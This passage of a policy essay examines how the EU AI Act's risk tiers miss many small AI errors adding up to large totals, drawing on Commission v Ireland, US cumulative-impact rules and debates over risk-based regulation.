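The EU collects information from every industry, but mostly about systems above the lowest tier. For example, a tool that reads ordinary office letters would not normally need an entry in the EU's public database.

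Incident reports have a similar gap. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents: deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A single missed deadline fits none of these categories. If the misread letters came mostly from disabled people, the pattern might breach their rights. But somebody would have to notice the pattern before reporting it, and the provider would be required to report it only if the system were high-risk.

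The Act's duties on general-purpose AI models reach further across organisations. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and developers build other products on it. If such a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the EU-wide risks it could create, protect it against attack, and report serious incidents. Levy and Perl note that these duties apply to models trained using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

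Training compute is a poor guide to how much minor harm a model could do in total. A small model that reads letters in 50,000 offices could fall far below the threshold. But the Commission can also designate models below it, using reach as one criterion. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is one of the few places where the Act sets a number for how widely people use something.

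Even so, a provider that assesses systemic risk probably won't start with small harms such as missed deadlines. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider's duty to assess risks across the whole EU would help in counting small harms, but at present it serves mainly to prevent disasters.

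### Combining what each one knows

Organisations can estimate the total by combining what each of them knows, even if none of them sees everything. The supplier knows the number of runs, a regulator can estimate the error rate from samples, and ombudsmen and courts see some of the consequences. If the supplier reports 20 million runs and the samples show an error rate of 0.15%, the estimate is 30,000 mistakes, and nobody has to hand over a customer's letters to produce it.

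Someone would have to combine the figures. Smuha proposes that a public body, new or existing, gather and publish independent information about AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Smuha concedes that AI's effects are often harder to measure than an oil spill. The body could track the more concrete parts of something as abstract as the rule of law, as existing indexes do, but the result would be much rougher than a count of missed deadlines.

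A total put together in this way would not show whether the same people keep being harmed. An agency could find someone whom 40 organisations had wrongly refused by matching the organisations' records by name, but many people would reasonably object to a government database of everyone's refusals. The agency could instead ask a random sample of people what had happened to them. If a shared fault affected 0.5% of the population, a survey of 5,000 people would include about 25 of those affected. They could report being refused 40 times even if they did not know that AI was involved.

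### How environmental law treats small projects

Environmental regulators had to deal with small harms from unconnected sources long before AI. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Ireland* (1999) concerned size thresholds much like the cutoff for an AI risk tier. An EU directive required an assessment of any project likely to have significant effects on the environment. For many kinds of project, it let each country set thresholds for which ones to assess. Ireland exempted new forests under 70 hectares, peat extraction under 50 and land reclamation under 100.

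The Irish forestry rule already counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, so one developer couldn't easily split a forest into pieces. But ten developers could each plant 69 hectares side by side, 690 hectares in all, without any assessment.

In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 59 recent reclamation sites covering 256 hectares. The sites averaged just over 4 hectares, far below the 100-hectare limit. Landowners had bulldozed limestone pavement and destroyed archaeological remains without an impact assessment. Ireland replied that the sites made up less than 1% of the Burren's 30,000 hectares.

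The Court ruled against Ireland. It held that a country may not set a threshold that in practice exempts all projects of a certain type unless those projects, "when viewed as a whole", are unlikely to have significant effects. Auditors apply nearly the same test when deciding which errors are clearly trivial.

Several of Ireland's other arguments would sound familiar to anyone defending AI risk tiers:

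- Ireland said that the Commission hadn't proved any actual abuse of the thresholds. The Court answered that the defect was in the wording of the law, so the Commission didn't have to wait for harm.
- Ireland said that other laws already protected sensitive sites. The Court found nothing in the directive that excluded a site because another law protected it.
- Ireland said that the cost of an assessment would put an end to small-scale turf cutting. The Court didn't require an assessment of every small plot, and suggested several thresholds that varied with the type of project and its location.

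AI rules could also use several thresholds, with a lower one for tools that deal with people who can't easily correct a mistake, or for a model that thousands of organisations already use. Ireland has adopted case-by-case examination of projects, which Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025) covers.

The Commission lost on its argument about sheep farming, which it said had degraded large areas in the west of Ireland. The Court accepted that the farming had grown without restraint and might harm the environment. But the Commission hadn't shown that grazing more sheep was a "project", so the directive didn't apply. A rule that covers only new AI systems could likewise miss harm from heavier use of an existing one.

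The judgment doesn't give anyone a way to challenge the AI Act's tiers. Ireland lost because its thresholds conflicted with the directive's broader duty to assess any project likely to have significant effects. The AI Act has no such duty that overrides its tiers, because the Act itself defines which systems are high-risk.

American law has moved away from adding up small effects. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality told federal agencies to consider cumulative impacts, including those from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The Council dropped this definition in 2020, restored a version of it in 2022, and withdrew all its regulations on environmental reviews in 2025. The underlying statute still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, and they now follow their own procedures. Also in 2025, the Supreme Court held that the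 agency reviewing a Utah railway didn't have to study the oil drilling and refining the line might encourage, because those were separate projects.

Opponents of the American rule reasonably complained that almost any project adds to some larger problem, so an agency can't easily tell when its review is complete. A duty to add up minor AI uses would need firmer boundaries, such as a named model, a type of mistake and a one-year period.

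### The dispute over risk-based rules

Defenders of risk tiers argue that safeguards should be proportionate to risk. The Australian government, in a response that Fry describes, gave parcel sorting as an example of AI that needs no extra safeguards, and it is hard to disagree. In American banking, Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation for low-risk uses. Hsu adds that banks that were slow to adopt digital technology turned out to have taken the greater risk, and that the same could happen with AI.

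Defenders can also point out that other law still covers the lowest tier. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) explains that under the draft AI Act, general product safety law would act as a "safety net" for systems that aren't high-risk, and authorities could recall a dangerous one. The paper criticises the Act, however, and proposes relying mainly on liability, which makes a firm pay when its system breaks the law. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to find out what went wrong and retrain the system. The proposed scheme also considers how often a firm deploys a system, which a tier based only on purpose does not.

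In slides for a seminar in Helsinki, Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, wrote that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities AI could amplify in finance, but that more work is needed because of gaps in the data.

Liability law would do little about the 30,000 missed deadlines. If each costs somebody €40, the total is €1.2 million, but hardly anyone will sue over €40. Consumer groups in the EU can sometimes sue on behalf of many people, but they first have to discover that the cases are connected. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply from December 2026, compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a late fee. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

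Smuha distinguishes collective harm, the sum of harms to individuals, from societal harm, which damages an interest that everybody shares, such as fair elections or equal treatment. Someone who never encounters a biased system still has an interest in living in a society that doesn't discriminate. Smuha criticised the 2021 proposal for the AI Act for judging each high-risk system in isolation and ignoring the cumulative effects of widespread use. That criticism is slightly overstated, because the proposal required the Commission to consider how widely a type of system is used before adding it to the high-risk list, as does the final Act.

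Paz makes the more radical objection that rules based on risk tend to move harm instead of removing it. A company under pressure in one area may shift the work to a customer, a contractor or a less regulated industry. The regulated area then looks safer, and nobody measures the area that got worse. Paz wants regulators to map how organisations affect one another and simulate a rule before adopting it.

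The audit approach works much better for collective harm than for societal harm. The missed deadlines are the same kind of event wherever they happen, and a regulator can estimate their number. A count covering several industries would also catch some of the displacement Paz describes, since work that moved from a bank to its contractor would still be in the total. But adding up mistakes in court documents can't show how far people have lost trust in the courts, because trust also depends on which mistakes people hear about and whether anyone corrects them.

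Paz's simulations could model such effects, but they would need realistic figures for how often tools fail and how organisations respond. Defenders of risk tiers need some of the same figures, because their claim that other laws address the total harm depends on how much harm those laws leave unaddressed.
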